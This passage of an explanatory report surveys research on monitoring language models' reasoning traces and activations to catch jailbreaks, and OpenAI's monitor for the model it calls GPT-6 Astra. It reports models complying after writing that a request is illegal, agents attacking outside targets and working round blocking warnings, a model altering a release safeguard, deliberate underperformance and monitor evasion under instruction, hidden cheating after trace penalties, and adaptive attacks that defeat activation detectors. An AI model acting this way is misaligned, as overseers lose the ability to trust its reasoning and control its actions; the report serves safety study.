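The probe also had the highest F1 on the four other models, with scores from 54.8 to 75.1. Its lead was less consistent on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. On a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, a text classifier scored 61.1 on that measure and the probe scored 54.2. On the corresponding Qwen model, the two scored about the same.

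Seven computer science graduate students read 60 of the traces. Those who had seen no labelled examples averaged an F1 of 57, and those who had studied 100 examples averaged 52. The difference is small compared with the variation between readers, so it shows at most that the examples did not help. The two groups were right 78% and 76% of the time, but always predicting an unsafe answer would have been right about 73% of the time on the full set. One reader estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

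### Why the text misled its readers

In one trace that Chan and colleagues reproduce, s1.1 goes over both sides of a request, writes that the activity is illegal and that it should not respond, and then gives harmful instructions. A reader relying on the reasoning would have predicted a refusal. Several of the students had looked for words such as "illegal" and found no consistent link between them and what the model did next.

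The safety of the reasoning and the answer can differ in either direction. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses "escape" for harmless-looking reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, and "leak" for unsafe reasoning that leads to a safer-looking one. A classifier that predicts unsafe answers by looking for harmful content in the trace misses escapes and wrongly flags leaks. Leaks matter less to a provider that hides the trace, since users never see the harmful reasoning.

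The traces were easy to understand: Chan and colleagues inspected thousands and found them all in coherent English. A more likely explanation is that training on maths and science taught the models to discuss a problem at length, but not to act on a concern about safety. Korbak and colleagues expected traces to be most informative when a task is too hard to do without written working. A model can decide whether to refuse without written working, so it can write about the decision without the writing determining it.

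The activations may reflect the decision more directly, but the experiment shows only that they correlate with the answer. Chan and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the answer changed too.

### How early a warning can come

The researchers had an answer for every length of trace, so they could test whether a probe could predict the final answer from only the beginning of the trace. They let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Using the activations after 20 sentences, the probe had some success in predicting an answer that the model gave up to 50 sentences later. Probes trained for such forecasts scored between 50 and 60 over that distance when they used 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, and between 35 and 40 when they used five or fewer.

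Probes trained only on complete traces predict an unsafe answer better than probes trained specifically to forecast one. This suggests that the model often settles early on whether to comply and that the later reasoning elaborates on that choice.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's F1 score was already about 50, so the probe had partly learned from the request alone which requests this model tends to refuse. That score is nearly what GPT-4.1-nano achieved with the whole trace. The probe's score rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end of the trace. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction takes about half the trace.

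An early warning is most useful when the model can act before it finishes reasoning, such as by running a command as an agent, or when users can watch the trace. A provider that hides the trace and releases only the final answer can wait for the most accurate prediction and lose only computing time.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) develops the idea by following the probe's score across the whole trace instead of relying on a single reading. Its detector uses features such as the score's trend, sudden jumps and how long the score stays high.

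### Labelling what each sentence does

Chan and colleagues' monitors give one prediction for a whole trace, so a provider cannot tell from it where the reasoning went wrong. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for monitors that examine each sentence. The test contains 56,931 labelled sentences from 1,018 traces in which four open models moved toward complying with harmful requests.

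Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning. Ten of these roles are harmful, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, assuming a benign motive for the user, dividing the task into steps, or advising on concealment. Three help preserve safety, and three are neutral. The right label can depend on what the model does next. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, and as an empty disclaimer if it then helps. A monitor working in real time has to label the sentence before the model does either.

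Kakkar and colleagues measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 16 labels, which weights rare and common labels equally. The best ready-made monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples in its prompt, scored 0.56. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 0.64 after fine-tuning on the benchmark. Another ready-made model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, returned no usable label for 34% of sentences when its prompt contained examples. Kakkar and colleagues say such failures often happened because a model refused to process harmful text.

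Linear probes scored 0.46 to 0.50, worse than the fine-tuned text monitors. The probes scored above 0.85 when the researchers merged the labels into harmful and safe. A monitor that is very good at separating harmful from safe reasoning may therefore be poor at identifying the kind of harmful reasoning.

The labels are a weakness of the benchmark. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using examples from that work. The researchers checked that the two sets had similar proportions of each label, but this does not show that Claude and a person would give the same sentence the same label. A fine-tuned monitor could also gain part of its advantage by learning how Claude tends to label sentences.

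The benchmark also found that in 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, none of the five preceding sentences raised a safety concern or argued one away. This makes early intervention look harder, because in most of these cases a monitor that waits for reasoning against a refusal would find none just before the harmful content begins.

### ReasoningShield

Kakkar and colleagues took their traces from the training data for ReasoningShield, a pair of small models that judge whether a trace contains harmful material. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ReasoningShield after finding that ordinary moderation tools do worse on reasoning than on answers. For example, Meta's LlamaGuard-4 had an F1 of 44.7 on Grok-3's answers and 29.3 on Grok-3's traces. Traces are longer, change direction often, and may end with a safe conclusion after harmful details in the middle.

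ReasoningShield reads the request and the trace, identifies the type of risk, analyses the steps and gives a verdict. The larger version, with 3 billion parameters, had an F1 of 91.8 on traces from open models and 81.4 on traces from commercial models that were absent from its training data. These scores are not comparable with the probe's 69.1, because ReasoningShield recognises harm that is already in the text, while the probe predicts an answer that the model has not yet written.

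Much of ReasoningShield's advantage over larger models comes from its better prompt. On the open models' traces, GPT-4o scored 76.0 with a standard moderation prompt and 87.8 with ReasoningShield's. On the commercial models' traces, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 82.5 with ReasoningShield's prompt, slightly higher than ReasoningShield itself. ReasoningShield's main benefit is therefore that it needs little enough compute to run on every trace.

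ReasoningShield labels each trace as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Potentially harmful traces hint at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out. ReasoningShield correctly labelled 98.9% of harmful traces, 81.7% of potentially harmful ones and 89.6% of safe ones. Li and colleagues suggest acting automatically on traces labelled harmful and sending those labelled potentially harmful to human reviewers.

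A provider can also choose whether the middle level counts as unsafe. On one test of ordinary answers, counting it as safe raised precision from 83.0% to 96.4% but lowered recall from 88.0% to 72.0%. The choice resembles Anthropic's safety margin, except that the provider can change it without retraining the classifier.

### Text or activations

Chan and colleagues found activations more informative than text, while on HarmThoughts the fine-tuned text monitors did better than those using activations. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Activations can contain information about what the model is about to do before it appears in the text. On HarmThoughts, the task is to identify the role of a sentence the model has already written, which is mostly clear from the words, and the human and model labels were based only on those words.

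*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared text monitors with activation probes on jailbroken answers from Qwen2.5-32B that had no reasoning trace. When the monitors scored answers as the model wrote them, the best text monitor caught 94.8% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. The best probe caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. The text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation because the probe reused activations the model had already produced.

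Guan and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model. Text monitors given only its visible answers were generally more accurate than probes that also had access to its hidden reasoning. However, the probes used activations from a second model that processed the first model's text, so they may have missed information in the first model's own activations.

A text monitor also produces evidence that people can check, whereas a probe produces only a number. Reviewers examined ReasoningShield's analyses of 120 risky traces and found that 89.2% of the analyses pointed to material that supported the correct verdict. A provider could run a probe on all traffic and a text monitor on whatever the probe flags, much as Anthropic's cascade does with answers.

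### What to do with a warning

Stopping the model is the simplest response, since it needs only a score and a threshold, but it is also the most disruptive for a wrongly flagged user. *FreoStream* (2026) reduces that disruption by having a second model check each warning and assess where the text is heading. Generation continues during the check and stops only if the second model confirms the warning.

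Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that interrupts reasoning in real time. It looks for faulty reasoning, such as a logical error or an endless loop, rather than harmful content. The result shows that step-by-step interruption is workable, although the monitor cut off about 2% of valid traces.

Rewriting the reasoning could preserve a useful answer, but the provider has to know where the problem began and be able to restart the model from there. Chan and colleagues' findings also suggest that changing the text may not be enough. If a model can write that a request is illegal and still comply, inserting that statement may not make it refuse.

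The method in *Chain of Risk* changes a model's activations while it reasons. For each of 20 safety principles, the researchers average the activations on safe text and on unsafe text, then take the direction from one average to the other. The system pushes the activations toward the safe side, but only for principles on which they currently look closer to unsafe. This reduced the number of unsafe cases by 10.8%, 41.9% and 30.5% on three open models. More than half of the unsafe cases remained on every model, so the method would need to be combined with another safeguard.

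*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses warnings during training. A guard model finds the point at which a trace becomes unsafe, and the model being trained practises recovering from there. This could reduce the need to intervene later, but it also trains the model to write traces that pass a monitor. Korbak and colleagues warned that such training can make traces look safer without making the model safer.

A provider can also let the model finish and have it rewrite the answer. Guan and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training after further training on harmless data. Jailbreaks succeeded 50.0% of the time without a monitor and 4.2% of the time when a probe triggered either a refusal or a rewrite. Wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4% when the probe triggered refusals, and to 12.0% when it triggered rewrites. Rewriting worked less reliably on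 other models, because the model has to be capable enough to correct itself.

**Falling back** requires a suitably weak model, but the provider doesn't need to diagnose the reasoning. The provider should also discard the strong model's unfinished trace, because it may already contain the hard part of the solution and so give the weaker model the help that the provider means to withhold.

**Referring the case to review** is suited to traces that a monitor cannot classify confidently and to misuse that develops over days. It is too slow to protect a single answer unless the provider holds the answer back. Reviewers would need a text monitor to flag which passages to read, because the students did poorly with whole traces.

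### Harmless users and attackers who know about the monitor

Every prompt in Chan and colleagues' main test was harmful, so a false alarm meant that the probe predicted compliance when the model was about to refuse. Stopping the model in such a case wouldn't harm an honest user. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the probe would flag a chemistry student or a security engineer whom the model was right to help, and those false alarms matter most in deployment.

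ReasoningShield wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe traces in its test. That test drew heavily on safety datasets, so the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic. But where misuse is rare, most warnings would be false even at a much lower rate, as in the Codex example.

The models Chan and colleagues studied also differ from those most people use. They have 7 to 32 billion parameters and received no safety training after learning to reason. A commercial model that has learned to reason about its safety rules may connect its reasoning and its answer more closely, which would make text monitors more effective. But frontier models may come to write less informative traces, which would make monitoring harder.

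Most of the requests were direct, and nobody in the main experiment tried to deceive the probe. Li and colleagues went a little further and disguised each of 100 harmful traces in five ways. ReasoningShield still caught 87.3% of the 500 results, compared with 33.3% for LlamaGuard-4. However, the researchers did not adapt the disguises to ReasoningShield's verdicts, and they altered finished traces. A real attacker would have to get the model itself to write a disguised trace.

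Detectors that read activations have done badly against attackers who target them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attacker, so its true detection rate against this attack is unlikely to be above 1%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a similar failure of the detector HiddenDetect. Attackers who knew how it worked got harmful output undetected in 78% of attempts on one older open model and 90% on another.

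A monitor that reads text held up better in *TraceGuard* (2026), where the attacker could revise a trace up to 20 times in response to the monitor's verdicts. The monitor kept most of its advantage, though some attacks still got through. TraceGuard looks for hidden triggers that corrupt a model's reasoning, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

The two activation detectors that failed classified the user's prompt, which the attacker writes. Chan and colleagues' probe uses activations from the model's own reasoning, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. That might make the probe harder to evade, but an attacker with access to an open model could practise on copies of the model and the probe. None of these studies tested this kind of probe against such an attacker.

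## Monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra in deployment

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning trace during agentic tasks and can stop the model partway through one. Most of the monitors tested on open models had only text or activations, whereas this one also has access to the agent's actions. However, OpenAI built it mainly to catch an agent that oversteps its instructions, not a user who jailbreaks the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

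### What the monitor reads and when it steps in

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the reasoning trace alongside the agent's actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is doing something the user did not intend, such as transferring sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes. When it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation automatically.

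In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a hacking test, which gave OpenAI a reason to want such a monitor. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy expert Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools, and it based the external monitor on that system.

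The external monitor covers Astra's use of tools in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, an interface for developers. It does not cover an older interface in which Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. If requests through the Responses API carry nothing that links them to one another, the monitor can check them and send an alert, but it cannot follow the whole task or pause it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the family, have the GPT-5.6 safeguards instead.

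The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance, so the agent doesn't have to wait but may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Even a short delay matters a great deal when a single command can delete a database, though it matters little in an intrusion that takes hours.

False alarms can interrupt hours of legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that they can affect long-running agents. In some products, users can read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume, but API tasks cannot be resumed once stopped. Customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data may not get a detailed explanation.

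An OpenAI test gives some indication of how often the monitor might step in. OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, and a monitor flagged 34 of the results as something a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, a business running 1,000 independent tasks would have about a 47% chance of at least one flag. Some flags were correct, as when Astra altered a safeguard on software releases to finish a job, so the false alarm rate must be lower than the flag rate. Customers' work may also differ from that of OpenAI's staff.

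### The model's misbehaviour and the user's

OpenAI has a separate system for catching misuse. It uses the same kinds of probes, topical classifiers and safety reasoner as GPT-5.6 to detect help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI says this system scans messages and activations, and mentions the reasoning trace only when describing the other monitor.

The distinction matters because a jailbroken agent does what its user wants. If a criminal persuades Astra to break into a company's network, Astra is following its user's instructions, so a monitor that looks for departures from those instructions may find nothing wrong.

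The two systems probably overlap somewhat. Under OpenAI's threat model, an attack on a live outside target is unauthorised unless a trusted user has explicitly approved it, so the monitor might also catch some attacks by jailbreakers. The monitor is better suited to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The hijacked agent then acts against its user, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of an agent that transferred money because of instructions on a website.

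Other developers have said little publicly about auditing traces for jailbreaks. Anthropic mainly describes its defences as classifiers that check conversations and probes that read activations. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI co-wrote a 2025 statement (Korbak et al.) that supports monitoring traces for "the intent to misbehave", but this refers to the model's intent, not the user's.

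Reasoning traces already help developers find jailbreaks before release. OpenAI let its internal red-teamers read Astra's reasoning, which showed them why an attack had worked or failed and helped them improve the attack.

### Why developers avoid training the trace

Training a model not to produce the bad reasoning a monitor finds can teach it to hide that reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) took an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks and penalised it when its trace revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often continued to cheat.

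A simple example shows why. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test, passes 20% of the time when it works honestly and always passes when it cheats. A penalty of 0.9 applies if the trace mentions cheating. The average rewards are then:

- cheating openly: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- working honestly: 0.2
- cheating without mentioning it: 1.

The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, but silent cheating is better than both. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, because it never applies to silent cheating.

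Korbak and colleagues conclude that monitoring reasoning traces is promising but misses some misbehaviour, and that the ability to do it could easily be lost. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its trace.

Developers can also train a trace by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded reasoning traces while training some earlier models and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely reassuring, and the reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. For Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the trace.

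When the trace is left untrained, it may contain harmful detail that the answer withholds. A model might work through a dangerous procedure in the trace and then describe it only in general terms in the answer. The safe answer then protects people only if the user never sees the trace. Training the trace to be harmless would prevent this but could make the trace less reliable as evidence, so providers hide it instead.

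In 2026, researchers recovered hidden traces from several providers' models, so hiding the trace is not fully reliable. An attacker who obtains a trace may get both the withheld detail and the kind of insight that helped OpenAI's red-teamers.

Hidden traces also make outside auditors' work harder. AISI planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cybersecurity tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it used the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when it measured the frequency of references to being tested in Astra's traces.

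Some kinds of training might make traces more useful as evidence. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a trace T for its mutual information with the model's output A:

I(T; A) = H(A) − H(A | T).

H(A) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(A | T) is the uncertainty after reading it. In Chan and colleagues' example, a model often writes that a request is illegal and then complies, so that statement gives little information about the answer and receives little reward. The method does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one.

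Bakker and Anwar's method improved monitorability in three models with degraded traces. It also helped text monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models with undegraded traces. However, it rewards a trace for revealing the answer and not for being harmless, so providers would still have to hide traces from users.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI could still describe models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Six months later it reported a substantial decline for Astra. Its main tests use a score defined in *Monitoring monitorability*:

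score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, while one that correctly classifies 90% of each kind of case scores 0.81.

OpenAI gave monitors only the reasoning trace, only the actions, or both. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when monitors had only the trace, and generally lower when they had both. Most of the trace-only decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces.

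Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor was given only the models' actions. In some tests, Astra's answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored higher only because it hid stolen data less skilfully than Sol did.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI measures this by giving models instructions to follow while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra filled the trace with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

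This is possible only if the model can answer without written reasoning, and Astra can do so on harder problems than before. AISI tested it on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and estimated that it could solve problems 30.9 minutes long half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems during training.

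OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave and measured how often monitors noticed.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | What the monitor saw | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, with no mention of a monitor | Trace only | 100% |
| Attack a planted target | Trace and actions | 100% |
| Fail questions on dangerous knowledge and avoid detection | Trace only | Below 11% |
| Fail programming tasks and avoid detection | Trace only | 0% |
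| Fail programming tasks and avoid detection | Trace and actions, using the first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system | 2.1% |

Recall on the dangerous-knowledge questions was nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means much of the change is recent. The results also depend on the kind of misbehaviour. An attack on a forbidden target is obvious from the agent's actions, but a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one unless the trace shows that it was intentional.

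In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage safety-related services while doing ordinary programming. A specialised monitor that had access to everything caught nearly all the attempts. OpenAI's production system was less reliable and sometimes failed to assign them the highest priority, which alerts the security team.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI gave it secret maths problems hard enough to need written working, a monitor with access to everything always detected them. Astra may be able to evade monitors mostly on tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down, but AISI's estimate suggests that models can do increasingly hard tasks this way.

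The decline is smaller in GPT-6 Sol, which followed instructions about its trace in 23.2% of cases and did not evade the monitor in the test with the planted target. A provider that handed a suspicious task from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would be switching to a weaker model that is also easier to monitor.

### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes its input through each of its layers once for every token it writes. With recurrent depth, it repeats some of the layers before writing the next token. If a model has L layers and runs a block of B of them r times, its effective depth is

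L + (r − 1)B.

For example, a model with 60 layers that runs 30 of them three times has an effective depth of 120. This lets the model do more reasoning without more weights, but the results of the extra passes stay in its activations, where nobody can read them as text.

OpenAI did not deny using the technique but said it had limited its use so that the reasoning stays legible. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning in one step, so Astra should still have to write down much of its work.

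The limit on depth is only partly reassuring, because what a model can do without written reasoning can grow quickly even when depth stays within the range Pachocki described. AISI's estimate of this ability rose more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace. A limit on depth would not address the other possible causes. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text after their first stage of training do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase a model's control over its trace.

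Many critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 statement, which asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI did report the decline in Astra's system card, and said there that it was still investigating the causes.

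A later OpenAI study, published in November, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. If this is right, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to have reversed the decline. OpenAI says it will not accept further declines in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit.

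### Better behaviour, judged partly from the trace

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in testing. On especially hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked a planted target outside the assignment 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. When a warning blocked them from finishing a task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In the simulation based on Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

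The first two tests measure what the models did, but the third relies partly on their reasoning traces. If Astra's traces reveal less, some of its misbehaviour may have gone unnoticed. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases but only half of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 68, a reduction of only 16%. The real gap in detection rates is probably smaller because the monitor also sees the models' actions.

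Astra may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In the Codex simulation, its traces mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol after excluding cases where either model mentioned a test, but a model that writes less of its reasoning might suspect a test without recording it. In Apollo's tests, the rate of such mentions reached 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

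AISI's results were less favourable than OpenAI's. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its trace what the rules allowed and then broke them. This resembles Chan and colleagues' finding that written concern does not reliably predict what a model does next.

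*Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside critique, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if trace monitoring stops working. OpenAI uses probes against misuse, but it is still investigating whether monitoring activations could replace trace monitoring for detecting the model's own misbehaviour.

### A jailbreaking user and an evasive model

In most of its evasion tests, OpenAI told Astra what to do and often told it to hide the fact. A user who has jailbroken the model could give the same instructions, so these tests resemble a jailbreak more than a model pursuing its own aims. The results are therefore a serious warning to any provider that plans to audit traces for jailbreaks.

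In one way, the sabotage tests were harder for the monitors than a real jailbreak would be, because OpenAI removed the secret instructions from the record before the monitors saw it. A deployed monitor can read the user's messages, including any request to hide the reasoning.

When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace but did not ask it to evade detection, Astra wrote much less and the trace-only monitor caught fewer attacks. This result is better evidence of how Astra might behave without a request to evade detection. However, Astra was still attacking the target on instructions, so the test does not show that it would choose to attack.

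Evidence about Astra's behaviour transfers less well between the two adversaries. Its restraint in the hacking tests does not show how it would act after a jailbreak, and its ability to refuse most jailbreak prompts does not show whether it would try to evade a monitor for its own reasons.

A user can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but a model that misbehaves regularly has to escape detection every time, because the provider can investigate and retrain it after a single discovery. Even with a recall of 2.1%, OpenAI's monitor would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of 50 deliberate failures if each detection were independent. This figure overstates the protection if the monitor keeps missing the same kind of case, and reviewers would still have to recognise the correct flag among the false alarms. Catching a later failure also doesn't help if the first undetected action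 is catastrophic.

Users can also learn more from being caught than a model can, because they see when a task stops and can change their next request, while a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Further training could still teach a model to avoid the monitor if detection affects its rewards.

The need to reason in writing on hard tasks limits both adversaries. If a jailbroken Astra had to work out a long, difficult exploit, it would probably leave evidence in its trace, as it did with the secret maths problems. To act on that evidence, OpenAI's monitor would have to check whether the user should get such help, as well as whether the agent is following the user's instructions.
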